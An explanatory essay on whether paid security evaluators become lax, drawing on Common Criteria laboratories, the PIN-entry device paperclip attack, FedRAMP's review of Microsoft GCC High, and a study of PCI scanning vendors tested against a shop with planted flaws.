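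In 1970 a US Defense Department task force under Willis Ware recommended that experts acting for the authority responsible for a computer system should test it before it held secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA) later tested systems this way. The Defense Department set up an evaluation centre there in 1981 and published the Orange Book in 1983.

The evaluators had no client to please, and vendors found them hard to satisfy. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, says they demanded design documents even for the lower grades, where the Orange Book required very little documentation. Vendors hired people to write papers that satisfied the evaluators but didn't guide the engineers. One former vendor employee thought that evaluators "made up" interpretations when a product worked in an unfamiliar way. Lipner reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later worked at Microsoft,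 so he had seen both sides. His account suggests that removing the client's influence isn't enough to produce a good assessment, because an evaluator can also be too strict or strict about the wrong things.

Government evaluation was slow, too. A vendor needed a government sponsor to have a product evaluated, and Anderson and Fuloria report that evaluations often took two to three years, so certified products lagged well behind the market. Lipner's yearly figures add up to only 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of newer versions.

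European governments had already let commercial laboratories do the less demanding evaluations for a fee, and the NSA planned to do the same. According to the Trusted Product Evaluation Program's *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ* (1996), vendors would hire and pay an accredited laboratory, and government oversight would "assure continued quality and fairness". In 1997 the NSA and NIST formed the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which still runs the American scheme. In October 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Britain agreed to recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, which spared vendors a separate evaluation in each country.

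The number of certified products then rose quickly. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) reported about 20 on NIAP's list in January 2002 and 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. The laboratories don't account for all of this growth, because US policy also created demand by requiring evaluated products, from July 2002, in systems that handle classified information.

The gain in speed depended on the product. The seven evaluation assurance levels in the Common Criteria indicate how deeply a laboratory examines a product, not how secure the product is. Yasin (2004), in *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria*, gives typical figures from the American laboratories. A level 2 evaluation, common for firewalls and routers, took four to six months and cost $100,000 to $170,000. A level 4 evaluation, common for operating systems, took one to two years and cost $300,000 to $750,000. Vendors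 also needed about six months to prepare their documents, according to GAO, so the whole process for an operating system could take nearly as long as it had at the NSA. The clearer gain was in capacity, since eight or ten laboratories could work at once and vendors paid them.

### The race to the bottom

Ross Anderson, Steven Murdoch and their colleagues at Cambridge argue that this arrangement pushes laboratories to become more lenient. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

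1. The vendor chooses the laboratory and negotiates the fee.
2. The vendor wants a certificate quickly and cheaply, so it prefers a laboratory that asks few questions.
3. Laboratories compete for this work, so strict ones lose clients to lenient ones.
4. The government bodies that license laboratories do not punish leniency enough to cancel its advantage.
5. Laboratories therefore become more lenient over time.

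Nobody disputes that vendors choose and pay the laboratories. Many vendors, but not all, have little reason to pay for a thorough one. Wesley Higaki, who managed certification at the security company Symantec, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* that "we're just going through the motions". But six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed products, and a vendor that values this might well choose a laboratory that finds faults.

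The evidence for the third premise, including the strict laboratories' complaints to Murdoch and his colleagues, is mostly hearsay, though from informed people. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Route Fifty that vendors who didn't get what they wanted from one evaluator were "walking down the street to a second evaluator". He insisted that people had observed this, but named no vendor or laboratory. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said that some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier than American ones. Anderson and Fuloria add that the promoters of a national medical database in Iceland chose a laboratory with little relevant expertise to evaluate its security target. None of this shows how often vendors shop around, or whether they mainly want leniency, speed or a lower price.

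GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that ran the UK scheme, disagreed with the fourth premise. It accepted that uncontrolled competition could start a race to the bottom, but said that certification bodies existed to prevent this. One certification body supervised all the British laboratories and took part in every evaluation that led to a certificate. The UK's national accreditation service regularly checked the laboratories and also audited the certification body, and schemes in other countries assessed the British one. GCHQ regarded revoking a licence as a last resort, and argued that the absence of revocations could equally mean that gentler methods were working.

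GCHQ was right about revocations, which would be rare under either good or weak supervision. The rest of its answer describes the checks without showing that they catch lenient laboratories. GAO points out that accreditation does not guarantee a laboratory's performance. The American certification body was also struggling to keep up. In fiscal year 2005, it lost about ten of the people who reviewed laboratories' work. A replacement needed 12 to 24 months of training, and the number of products under evaluation had grown sevenfold since 2002.

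### When strictness pays

The two sides disagree about whether supervision costs a lenient laboratory more than leniency earns it. Let *G* be the extra profit a laboratory makes in a year by being lenient, including clients it would otherwise lose to a more lenient rival. Let *p* be the chance that someone exposes it that year, and *L* the future profit it would lose as a result. A laboratory that cares only about money stays strict if

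*G* < *p* × *L*.

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Gain from leniency (*G*) | Chance of exposure (*p*) | Loss if exposed (*L*) | Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor chooses, light supervision | $300,000 | 5% | $4 million | $200,000 | Lenient |
| Certification body repeats more tests | $300,000 | 10% | $4 million | $400,000 | Strict |
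| Exposure does twice the damage | $300,000 | 5% | $8 million | $400,000 | Strict |
| Scheme owner assigns the laboratory | $50,000 | 5% | $4 million | $200,000 | Strict |
| Laboratory's name stays secret | $300,000 | 0.1% | $4 million | $4,000 | Lenient |

In the first row, the laboratory would become strict if the chance of exposure rose above 7.5%. Assigning laboratories lowers the gain from leniency, though a laboratory on a fixed fee still profits by skipping tests. If the laboratory's name stays secret, even a severe penalty has little effect. In the last row, the loss would have to exceed $300 million for strictness to be more profitable than leniency.

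Larger penalties may also work less well than the table suggests. Overseers are already reluctant to remove assessors, so raising *L* could lower *p*. The model also leaves out professional pride, which probably keeps many evaluators strict even when leniency would be more profitable, and honest mistakes, which would happen no matter who paid.

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, proposed raising the chance of exposure by rewarding anyone who found a flaw in equipment that the public had to rely on. The reward would be $10,000 for a product evaluated at level 3 and $100,000 at level 4. The certification body would pay it, which would give that body a financial reason to discipline careless laboratories.

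### The PIN-entry device and the paperclip

Drimer and his colleagues made that proposal after they had broken into two of the most common card terminals in Britain. When a customer typed in a PIN, the terminal sent it to the chip on the card for checking. British banks had saved perhaps $1 a card on 70 million accounts by choosing cards that could not decrypt a PIN, so the terminal sent it unencrypted. The card sent back a copy of the data on its magnetic strip. A thief who recorded the PIN and this data could make a magnetic copy of the card and withdraw cash from a machine that didn't read chips.

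The devices were supposed to prevent this. A device could qualify under Visa's rules if defeating its tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per device, or if planting a bug to steal PINs cost that much, took more than ten hours or set off an alarm. APACS, the British banks' trade association, had its own protection profile, which required a device to detect any added PIN-tapping equipment "with a high probability" or respond automatically to keep the data safe. The Ingenico i3300 had passed both evaluations, and the Dione Xtreme had passed Visa's.

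The researchers bought both models online for less than $20 each. The Ingenico had a switch that detected opening and a layer of sensors that detected drilling. But it had a compartment at the back for optional cards, and its designers had left one-millimetre holes in the circuit board behind that compartment. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through the compartment wall and one of these holes until it touched the line that carried the PIN. The paperclip left no mark on the outside, and the compartment had room for a small recorder. For the Dione, they drilled a hole 0.8 millimetres wide and inserted a needle. With practice, they could attach either tap in minutes. They then repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, and captured a journalist's card details and PIN with the consent of the journalist and the shop's owner.

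In November 2007 the researchers sent their findings to GCHQ, Visa, APACS and the two manufacturers. They asked to see the evaluation reports and asked whether the laboratories would lose their licences. Visa and Ingenico did not answer, and Verifone, which by then owned the Dione brand, referred them to the other bodies. APACS replied that the earlier evaluations had found no specific vulnerabilities that needed further protection, that the attack was harder than the researchers claimed, and that criminals had simpler methods. It refused to withdraw the devices, name the laboratory, say which country had licensed it or release the laboratory's report.

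GCHQ then explained that the Ingenico device had been "evaluated" but not "certified". Anyone can pay a laboratory to evaluate a product using the published Common Criteria. Certification also requires a national body's review and a published report, and the Ingenico had neither. APACS had approved it based on the laboratory's secret report, and as far as the researchers could tell, no certification body knew about the evaluation.

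GCHQ objected only to false claims that a product was "certified", and let anyone call a product "Common Criteria Evaluated". Few shopkeepers or cardholders would have noticed the difference. Even the official website listed certified products under the title "List of Evaluated Products". Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009), in *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices*, report that the title changed after they published their findings, and that the list still contained no PIN-entry devices in November 2009. They also mention a defendant convicted of a £2 million fraud that involved tampering with such devices. British banks often told customers who complained of fraud that they must have been careless with their PINs, so a worthless evaluation could cost a cardholder money.

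This is strong evidence of lax assessment, because the devices did not meet the written requirements. An earlier survey, written with help from Ingenico's engineers and apparently completed mostly in 2005, had already described the same classes of weakness. Drimer and his colleagues also thought the requirements might have been impossible to meet in a cheap, compact device, because a thief could perhaps hide a thin circuit inside the card slot, though they had not built one. Even if they were right, a competent laboratory should have failed the devices or told APACS that its profile was unrealistic.

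The case is weaker evidence that the vendor's money caused the leniency, because outsiders don't know which laboratory it was or how it reached its verdict. Nor does it refute GCHQ's defence of certification, since the laboratory worked without the supervision GCHQ was defending. Visa's evaluation is a bigger problem for GCHQ's general argument, because Visa approved the laboratories for its own scheme and both devices still passed.

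### Flaws in certified products

An assessment can miss a flaw because its scope was narrow, the standard was weak or the attack was unknown at the time, so a flaw or break-in discovered after certification does not by itself show that the assessment was lax.

Some of the clearest failures came from evaluations with a narrow scope. Anderson and Fuloria describe a certificate for Windows NT that covered only workstations without disks, which few customers used. The IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant device that banks used to store cryptographic keys, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a North American scheme in which vendors also choose and pay the laboratory. Murdoch and colleagues explain that the evaluation covered the hardware but not the banking software that ran on it. An attacker could make the software generate two short keys and find them by trying every possibility, which took two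 days in 2001. The attacker could then join them into a long key that the device accepted, and use it to extract the bank's keys without tampering with the hardware. The certificate misled most buyers even though the laboratory may have done everything its contract required.

FIPS 140 laboratories also passed many encrypted USB drives that turned out in 2009 to share a fatal flaw, according to Cryptosmith's *Computer Security Product Evaluations*. Those drives probably belong in the same category, since the flaw was in how software on the user's computer unlocked them.

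In 2013 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues examined more than two million RSA keys from the cards that Taiwan's citizens used to prove their identity online. They worked out the two prime numbers that must stay secret for a key to be secure in 184 cases, including 103 keys that shared a prime with another card, because the chips had sometimes produced numbers far from random. Germany had certified the chip under the Common Criteria. The chip offered tests that should have caught the failure, but the software on some cards had not switched them on. That points to the limited scope of the chip's certification more than to a lax chip laboratory. But Taiwan also advertised the cards as having passed FIPS 140, and a laboratory that examined the finished card had a better chance of noticing the problem.

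ROCA, which Matúš Nemec and colleagues disclosed in 2017, is harder to classify. To save time, a code library from the chip maker Infineon generated primes with a special structure that an attacker could exploit to recover the secret key. Breaking a 2048-bit key took at most about 100 years on one processor core, and an attacker could divide the work among thousands of rented machines. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, and the library had passed Common Criteria evaluations at level 5. The attack was new but built on a method from 1996. The Common Criteria also leave the mathematical quality of cryptography to national schemes, so the standard gave laboratories little help. A weak standard and a new attack probably explain most of the failure, though an experienced cryptographer might well have questioned such unusual primes.

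TPM-Fail, which Daniel Moghimi and colleagues disclosed in 2019, is stronger evidence of laxity. They found that the time a security chip from STMicroelectronics took to produce a signature varied slightly with secret numbers, and they used those differences to recover a 256-bit key. The chip had a level 4 certificate. Cryptographers had known about timing attacks since 1996, and such chips are supposed to resist them.

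Thomas Roche of the French laboratory NinjaLab disclosed a similar flaw, EUCLEAK, in 2024. Infineon's library leaked information about secret keys through the electromagnetic signals a chip gave off during one calculation. An attacker with physical access to a YubiKey, a small device people use to log in, and about €10,000 of equipment could copy it. Roche reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels of attack testing. Evaluators had long known that this kind of calculation should take the same time whatever the secret. Neither the scope of the evaluations nor the novelty of the flaw explains the failure well, which leaves lax evaluation. The laxity may have come from a shared blind spot, since nothing links it to vendors' fees.

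Those 80 evaluations were probably not independent attempts to find the flaw, because a laboratory that evaluates a passport or a login device usually relies on the existing certificate for the chip inside. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, some of whom had helped to discover ROCA, built a tool, sec-certs, that reads certification documents and traces which products rely on others. In a 2024 study of 5,394 Common Criteria certificates, they found just a dozen components that at least 10% of the certified products relied on. One laboratory's mistake can therefore affect hundreds of certificates even if every later laboratory follows the rules.

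A second sec-certs study matched certified products to a public database of vulnerabilities. It found that some security requirements correlated with fewer and less serious flaws, which suggests that parts of the process help. The correlations could mislead, because researchers look harder at popular products, and vendors that choose demanding requirements may be more careful anyway. Lipner is more pessimistic, writing that once independent researchers began hunting for vulnerabilities in the late 1990s, evaluated products fared no better under attack than others.

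### Why every product passed

In October 2004 NIAP's director, Jean Schaffer, said that 100% of the products its laboratories had evaluated had gained approval. Schaffer also said that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of the products and led vendors to add or extend security features in about 40%, as Yasin reported. Vendors made these changes during the evaluation, and NIAP counted the repaired products. Shostack, in *Common Criteria*, attributed the lack of failures to vendors being able to keep coming back in secret until they passed. Even strict laboratories could eventually approve every product under these conditions, so the approval rate alone does not prove leniency.

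GAO found more support for this explanation. NIAP officials said that nearly every product had software flaws and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But vendors could remove a flawed feature from the evaluation, which let the product pass without a repair.

The pass rate is therefore almost useless as a measure of strictness. To judge strictness, an outsider would need to know how many vendors gave up, how many moved to another laboratory, and how many flaws they repaired rather than excluded. NIAP had not collected the laboratories' records of flaws and fixes, which its officials blamed on nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors. After GAO recommended that NIAP consider collecting such figures, the Defense Department said it had begun to do so.

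### What the authorities changed

NIAP responded mainly by giving vendors and laboratories less to decide. According to Lipner, some Common Criteria schemes had begun to doubt by 2005 whether evaluations worked, and their members eventually concluded that closely reviewing design documents brought no benefit. NIAP moved to common protection profiles that also set the tests a laboratory must run. Vendors can no longer avoid a required feature by leaving it out of the security target. A laboratory that skips a prescribed test is also easier to catch than one that makes a generous judgment. This raises *p* in the model.

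A laboratory following a fixed list of tests may miss an attack that isn't on it. Even if a profile had required testers to open the case and drill into it, they could still have missed the paperclip attack. In 2014 NIAP went further, stating that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost and that it would test only specified features. The Common Criteria countries also revised their agreement that year and now recognise one another's certificates mainly for shared profiles and for evaluations up to level 2, which limits how much a vendor can gain by finding a lenient laboratory abroad.

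Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019, though it still recognises those from other countries. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre now prefers other ways of judging products. The decision ended the British authorities' conflict between disciplining local laboratories and protecting confidence in them, but it left British buyers dependent on foreign supervisors. Weak demand for British certificates would also explain the decision, so it does not show that GCHQ had lost the argument with Anderson and Murdoch.

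The European Union instead built a common scheme, the EUCC, which has applied since February 2025 and replaces the national Common Criteria schemes of its member states. Evaluations under way at that point had until February 2026 to finish under the old rules. The EUCC offers two levels of assurance, "substantial" and "high". Vendors must deal with vulnerabilities found after certification, and authorities can suspend or withdraw a certificate. National authorities must also check a risk-based sample of at least 4% of certificates each year. If those checks repeat some of the laboratory's tests, they will be the closest thing the Common Criteria have had to a routine back-check.

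Vendors still choose and pay the laboratory under the EUCC. They also have more choice of certifier than before, because private companies may issue certificates at the "substantial" level, and at the "high" level if the national authority approves or delegates the task. A vendor may then pay both the laboratory and the body that reviews its work. GCHQ's answer to the race to the bottom relied on a single government body that supervised every British laboratory and did not compete for clients. Where private certifiers compete, the EUCC has to rely much more on accreditation and the national authorities' yearly sample.

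## FedRAMP assessors and the doubts left out of their reports

GCHQ defended paid laboratories by saying that government staff supervised them. FedRAMP also has government staff who check the work of paid assessors. These reviewers spent years asking how Microsoft protected data in Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of email, messaging and office services for sensitive government data. They never got an answer that satisfied them, but they approved the product anyway. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), published by the news organisation ProPublica, reconstructed the dispute from internal memos, emails and minutes, and from interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

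### The review of GCC High

Microsoft's GCC High reached FedRAMP through the Justice Department. Microsoft hired an assessor, and the department did its own evaluation. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, approved the product and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP's online marketplace then listed GCC High as "in process", which gave the product free advertising. When FedRAMP began its own review in April 2020, little work should have remained, because everyone was using the same requirements.

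The reviewers quickly noticed that they lacked an adequate data-flow diagram, which shows how information travels between servers and where the system encrypts it. They asked Microsoft for one for each service in GCC High. Microsoft said that was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where along the route the system encrypted and decrypted data. The reviewers supplied a template, but the diagrams Microsoft sent back never had the detail they needed. One former reviewer told ProPublica that they "never got past Exchange."

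In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers stole emails from GCC, a cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorised. The White House asked for a briefing, and FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, concluded that it would support him in standing firm. That October he ended the review of GCC High. He told Microsoft that his staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, but still could not see where the security gaps were. Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted an authorisation.

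Microsoft looked for allies in government instead. At a December 2023 meeting, John Bergin, its liaison with FedRAMP, argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the Justice Department and the assessor because they had already reviewed GCC High. Rogers, by then the Justice Department's chief information officer, backed him and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who were there.

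Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team set the diagrams aside and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly, but finished only Exchange Online and the messaging service Teams. It found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions, and warned agencies of unknown risks in a cover report. Microsoft said it had never received those findings from FedRAMP and that it has since met the conditions.

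### What the assessors allegedly said in private

Coalfire was the first firm to assess GCC High for Microsoft, and Kratos later replaced it. According to a follow-up article by ProPublica, a former FedRAMP reviewer told Dudley and Burke that both firms "readily admitted" to FedRAMP in 2020 that Microsoft made it "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed for a proper assessment. The reviewer said both firms had recommended the product anyway.

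The firms allegedly made these admissions through a confidential channel. FedRAMP recognised that assessors might not want to anger the companies that paid them, so it encouraged assessors to tell it privately about any criticism they would not raise with the client or put in an official report. People who had worked with FedRAMP said the channel revealed problems that the government might otherwise have missed, but acknowledged that it undermined the point of having independent assessors.

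FedRAMP's channel for private criticism from assessors is probably better evidence about official reports in general than the disputed conversations over GCC High. FedRAMP would have had little reason to invite private criticism if it had expected assessors to include all of it in their reports. But nobody has published a count of how often assessors used the channel, so its existence doesn't establish how many reports left out something important.

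A private warning also reaches only FedRAMP, not the agencies that read the assessor's report when considering a cloud service. FedRAMP can use the warning to decide what to ask the provider, but would struggle to cite it as a reason for refusal without exposing the assessor. Private warnings may even make reports less candid, because assessors can feel they have done their duty by warning FedRAMP.

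Kratos denies the reviewer's account and told ProPublica that it "absolutely refutes" the idea that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. It stood by its recommendation and said that Microsoft had submitted every diagram FedRAMP required. It described its talks with FedRAMP as collaboration, not back-channelling. Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to answer them. Microsoft said it knew of no back channel and had always responded to requests from Kratos and FedRAMP.

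The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Kratos could have received every document on FedRAMP's list and still have told FedRAMP that the documents did not explain how the encryption worked. Whether its assessment was lax would then depend on the requirements at the time. If Microsoft had to prove that it encrypted the data at each step, an assessor that recommended GCC High without either seeing the proof or reporting its absence was lax. If Microsoft had to provide only a diagram, the assessor may not have been lax. Outsiders cannot settle this by reading the reports, because FedRAMP restricts access to them. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) reports that providers of the most sensitive services often keep the documents in their own online reading rooms.

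FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can eventually lead to loss of accreditation. The former reviewer said FedRAMP thought the firm "should be pushing back" more against Microsoft. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training. The plan shows that an overseer can act against an assessor it considers too soft, even one with a very large client. But if the reviewer is right about the back channel, FedRAMP wanted assessors to be firm with clients while also offering them a way to avoid it.

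GSA, FedRAMP's parent agency, did not answer questions about the back channel. It said the "correct process" is for an assessor to report such problems as a formal finding, so the provider has a chance to fix them. That would be fairer to the provider and more useful to agencies than a private remark. GSA also told ProPublica that the system creates no inherent conflict for auditors who behave ethically and honour their contracts, but an auditor can have a conflict of interest without giving in to it.

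### Separating the causes

The fact that clients pay their assessors best explains why an assessor would tell FedRAMP one thing and write another in its report, but it does not explain why the information was missing in the first place. There is no evidence that Microsoft threatened either firm, or that it replaced Coalfire for being too critical. The two-year ban on assessing a service after advising on it would not have helped, since nobody has accused either firm of advising Microsoft.

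Microsoft's control of the information was a separate problem. FedRAMP's reviewers took no fee from Microsoft, yet they asked for the diagrams for three years without getting them. An assessor chosen at random and paid by the government would probably have failed too. Microsoft may not have been able to produce the diagrams. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers told ProPublica that the company's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which relied on decades-old code. But an assessor that cannot see how a system works can still say so in its report.

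Bergin blamed unclear requirements. He said the drawings had no standard, so something was always missing, and he called FedRAMP's requests a "rock fetching exercise". His complaint has some support from GAO, which found in 2019 that FedRAMP's guidance on requirements and responsibilities was not always clear. But FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template, and the reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail. Confusion over the format is therefore a poor explanation for years of delay, though it might explain the first few months.

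The wide use of Microsoft's GCC High explains its authorisation in 2024 much better than it explains the assessors' conduct in 2020, when the Justice Department was only beginning to use it. Agencies could deploy GCC High while FedRAMP reviewed it, and the department's approval encouraged others to adopt it. Microsoft also sold it to defence contractors such as Boeing, who had to use cloud services that met FedRAMP's standards. By late 2024, according to the reviewers' summary, refusing authorisation would have affected several agencies, and granting it with conditions was a "better value".

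### When public reviewers give way

In the GCC High case, FedRAMP's reviewers were stricter than the paid assessors and put their doubts in writing for agencies to read, but they still approved the product. This suggests that replacing paid assessors with public officials would not be enough to solve the problem.

FedRAMP was under pressure from other parts of the government. The Justice Department had used GCC High since 2020, and Rogers would have taken the blame for a serious breach if FedRAMP had never approved it. Eric Mill, then GSA's executive director for cloud strategy, said that staff and contractors thought the department was "too sympathetic to Microsoft's claims". Microsoft, which hired Rogers in 2025, said that she considers FedRAMP's approach misguided and thinks it improperly dismissed the department's extensive evaluations. The company also said that her hiring had "absolutely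 no connection" with decisions about GCC High.

FedRAMP could have refused authorization more easily if agencies had been required to wait for the end of a review. But a five-year review would then have kept the Justice Department on the government's old data centres, which it considered worse than the cloud. A faster review would need more staff, and FedRAMP now has only about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade.

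GSA now says that FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves whether a service is secure enough. That works only if agencies study the information. For its 2019 report, GAO examined ten systems at four agencies and found that the agencies' own security assessment reports fully summarised the relevant test results for only three of the ten systems. In one case, GSA had left out the results for 17 controls. The agencies wrote these reports about the controls they were responsible for, so the gaps suggest that public reviewers can be careless even when they have no client to please, but do not show that paid assessors were lax.

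Of the 23 agencies that responded to GAO, 22 said third-party assessments were beneficial, and officials explained that they spent less time on their own reviews as a result. This is good evidence that the assessments were convenient but weaker evidence that they were accurate, because an agency that relies on a report to save time is less likely to discover what is wrong with it. Officials also said that the quality of the security packages varied. They thought that a joint board of three departments reviewed services more thoroughly than single agencies did, although it took longer. GCC High had gone through a single agency's review. GAO later reported complaints from cloud providers that assessors were inconsistent.

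Agencies must also monitor a service after FedRAMP approves it, which is especially important when the approval depends on later improvements. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four other agencies and found that the agencies had fully monitored only three. They did not always review the material the providers sent them. GAO's samples were small and do not represent the whole government, but they give little reason to think that agencies would notice what an assessor had left out.

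### A client accused of deceiving its assessors

An assessor can also miss a problem because the client lies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025), a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer on 9 December 2025 over a cloud platform used by the US Army and other government customers. Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identified her former employer as Accenture Federal Services. Prosecutors allege that she hid the platform's deficiencies from third-party assessors in 2020 and 2021 and told colleagues to conceal its true state during tests and demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government itself.

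On 17 June 2026, the judge in *United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, refused Hillmer's request for a more detailed list of the alleged false statements. The case had not reached a verdict by that date. Hillmer is charged with two counts of wire fraud, one of major fraud against the government and two of obstructing a federal audit. In the obstruction counts, prosecutors treat a private assessor as a federal auditor, so a company that deceives the assessor it hired may be committing a federal crime.

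If the allegations are true, the assessors were deceived, and paying them differently would not have prevented it. They could not have reported faults they did not know about, though a more sceptical assessor might have caught the deception, for instance by insisting on testing the live system instead of watching a demonstration. Microsoft's reviewers were in a different position because they knew what they had not seen, and an assessor can report a gap such as a missing diagram.

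Kratos was also involved in this case. Prosecutors told the defence that Kratos had identified the more than 100 security controls and readiness requirements that the platform allegedly lacked, and according to the indictment, an outside firm warned Hillmer about them. Kratos evidently could find and record serious faults. But it is unclear from the ruling whether Kratos was assessing the platform or advising on it, and an adviser has much less reason than an assessor to hold back bad news.

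### What the 2026 rules ask of assessors

The 2026 rules give FedRAMP a clearer basis for disciplining an assessor it considers too lenient. Assessors must test a service accurately and completely, and must not let the provider's demands influence their findings. Incomplete testing is fairly easy to prove by repeating the tests, but influence is much harder to prove because an assessor that leaves out a doubt to please its client has no reason to record why.

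When FedRAMP certifies a service directly, the assessor makes no overall recommendation, so a firm with private doubts no longer has to endorse the whole product. FedRAMP has also abolished the separate assessment report for these certifications. An agency that sponsors a service under the older process, as the Justice Department did with GCC High, can still ask for one.

The ban on unpublished "ghost rules" addresses part of Bergin's complaint, but it could also help a provider that wants to withhold a detailed diagram. FedRAMP has stopped issuing templates and now lists the information it requires. If the list does not require a provider to show where it encrypts data, an assessor will find it harder to insist on seeing this.

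On the direct route, assessors have to explain their concerns during FedRAMP's own assessment, which could lead them to voice the kind of doubt that Coalfire and Kratos allegedly expressed in private. But the provider also takes part in that assessment, so assessors may have to criticise their clients in front of them. A firm that was afraid to put a criticism in its report may be just as reluctant to raise it with the client present, and neither the new recognition rules nor the guidance for assessors mentions a confidential way to do so.

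## Evidence of lax assessment in payment cards, privacy seals and SOC 2 reports

FedRAMP's reviewers had to judge Microsoft's assessors without knowing how secure the product was. Three computer scientists avoided that problem when they studied companies that scan online shops for the payment card industry. They built a system with known faults and hired the companies to examine it.

### A shop with 35 planted flaws

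Most online merchants need an approved scanning vendor to scan their website every quarter. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built a working online shop and put 35 security flaws in it. Six of the flaws concerned how the shop stored passwords and card data, which nobody can check from outside. A scanner could test for the other 29, and the PCI Council's guidelines required a merchant to fix 26 of those to pass.

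The researchers had six American companies scan a shop. After each scan, they fixed only what the company told them to fix, then ordered another scan, until the shop passed. All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws.

| Scanner | Approved by the PCI Council | Price per year | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $2,995 | 17 | 18 |
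| 2 | Yes | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | No | $804 | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | Yes | $495 | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $236 | 16 | 20 |

Scanner 4 ran on Scanner 1's equipment, so those two rows count as one result. Some of the flaws left behind were optional for a merchant to fix, but all seven that Scanner 2 left were mandatory.

Many of the missed flaws were hard to find. None of the six scanners detected SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form such as a login box, although each sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. The researchers then ran four general website scanners on the seven flaws that Scanner 2 had missed. The two commercial ones found none. One free scanner found an injection flaw in the customer login, and another found that the shop sent sensitive information unencrypted. A competent scanner could therefore have caught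 at least those two flaws, but the other five may have been beyond any automatic tool of the time.

The flaws that scanners detected but did not require the shop to fix are better evidence of lax assessment. All six found that the shop's database was open to the internet. The guidelines make that an automatic failure, but four treated it as minor and passed the shop. Scanners 1 and 4 reported 17 flaws but required repairs to only ten. Rahaman and colleagues conclude that five of the six companies broke the Council's guidelines, although they write in their abstract that none fully complied.

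Strictness also created needless work. Scanner 2 mistook the shop's currency menu for an injection flaw, and the researchers had to rewrite working code to get their certificate. A real merchant might well have chosen a different scanner the next year. The researchers argue more generally that a scanning company could earn more by being lenient, but they did not test this. They used Scanners 1 and 2 on free trials and paid for the other four, but they chose all six themselves, as a merchant would, so they had no comparison group chosen by someone else. Price was no guide to strictness either, since the $250 scanner left fewer flaws than the $2,995 one.

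Some of the companies have terms that forbid customers to publish test results, so the researchers kept all the names secret. This secrecy protects lenient companies and stops strict ones from using good results to attract careful merchants.

The researchers tested only four of the 97 approved scanners on the Council's list in April 2019, and they chose ones that looked reputable and that they could afford. They did not test QSAs, who visit their clients and see much more than a scanner does. Testing a QSA would take more than a rented web server. Scans also cover little of the standard. A scanner could check 31 of the 340 questions on the longest self-assessment form for merchants.

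The PCI Council told the researchers that it routinely warned or removed scanning companies in response to customers' feedback, and that it kept changing its own test systems so that they could not learn the answers. Changing the tests should help more than relying on feedback, since merchants seldom complain when a scan is too easy to pass.

### Flaws on 1,203 live sites

Rahaman and colleagues also wrote a tool that could check a live website for 17 of the flaws without disrupting it. In May 2019 they ran it on 1,203 sites that took card payments. They report that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have made them fail a scan, and 43% had two or more. Visitors could send sensitive information unencrypted on 169 sites, and 59 sites left a database port open to the internet.

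The study's best-known number, 86%, is weaker evidence than the test shop. The researchers did not check that the sites held certificates. They assumed most did, because merchants need to show compliance to keep their accounts with acquiring banks. A bank might not have asked for a scan, or the flaw might have appeared after the last one.

The most common mandatory flaw, found on 63% of the sites, was a home page that loaded another company's script without checking whether it had been altered. Thieves steal card numbers by tampering with such scripts. But PCI DSS did not explicitly require sites to check the integrity of scripts until version 4.0 in 2022, and that requirement covers payment pages. A scanning company could reasonably have read the earlier rules more narrowly than the researchers did.

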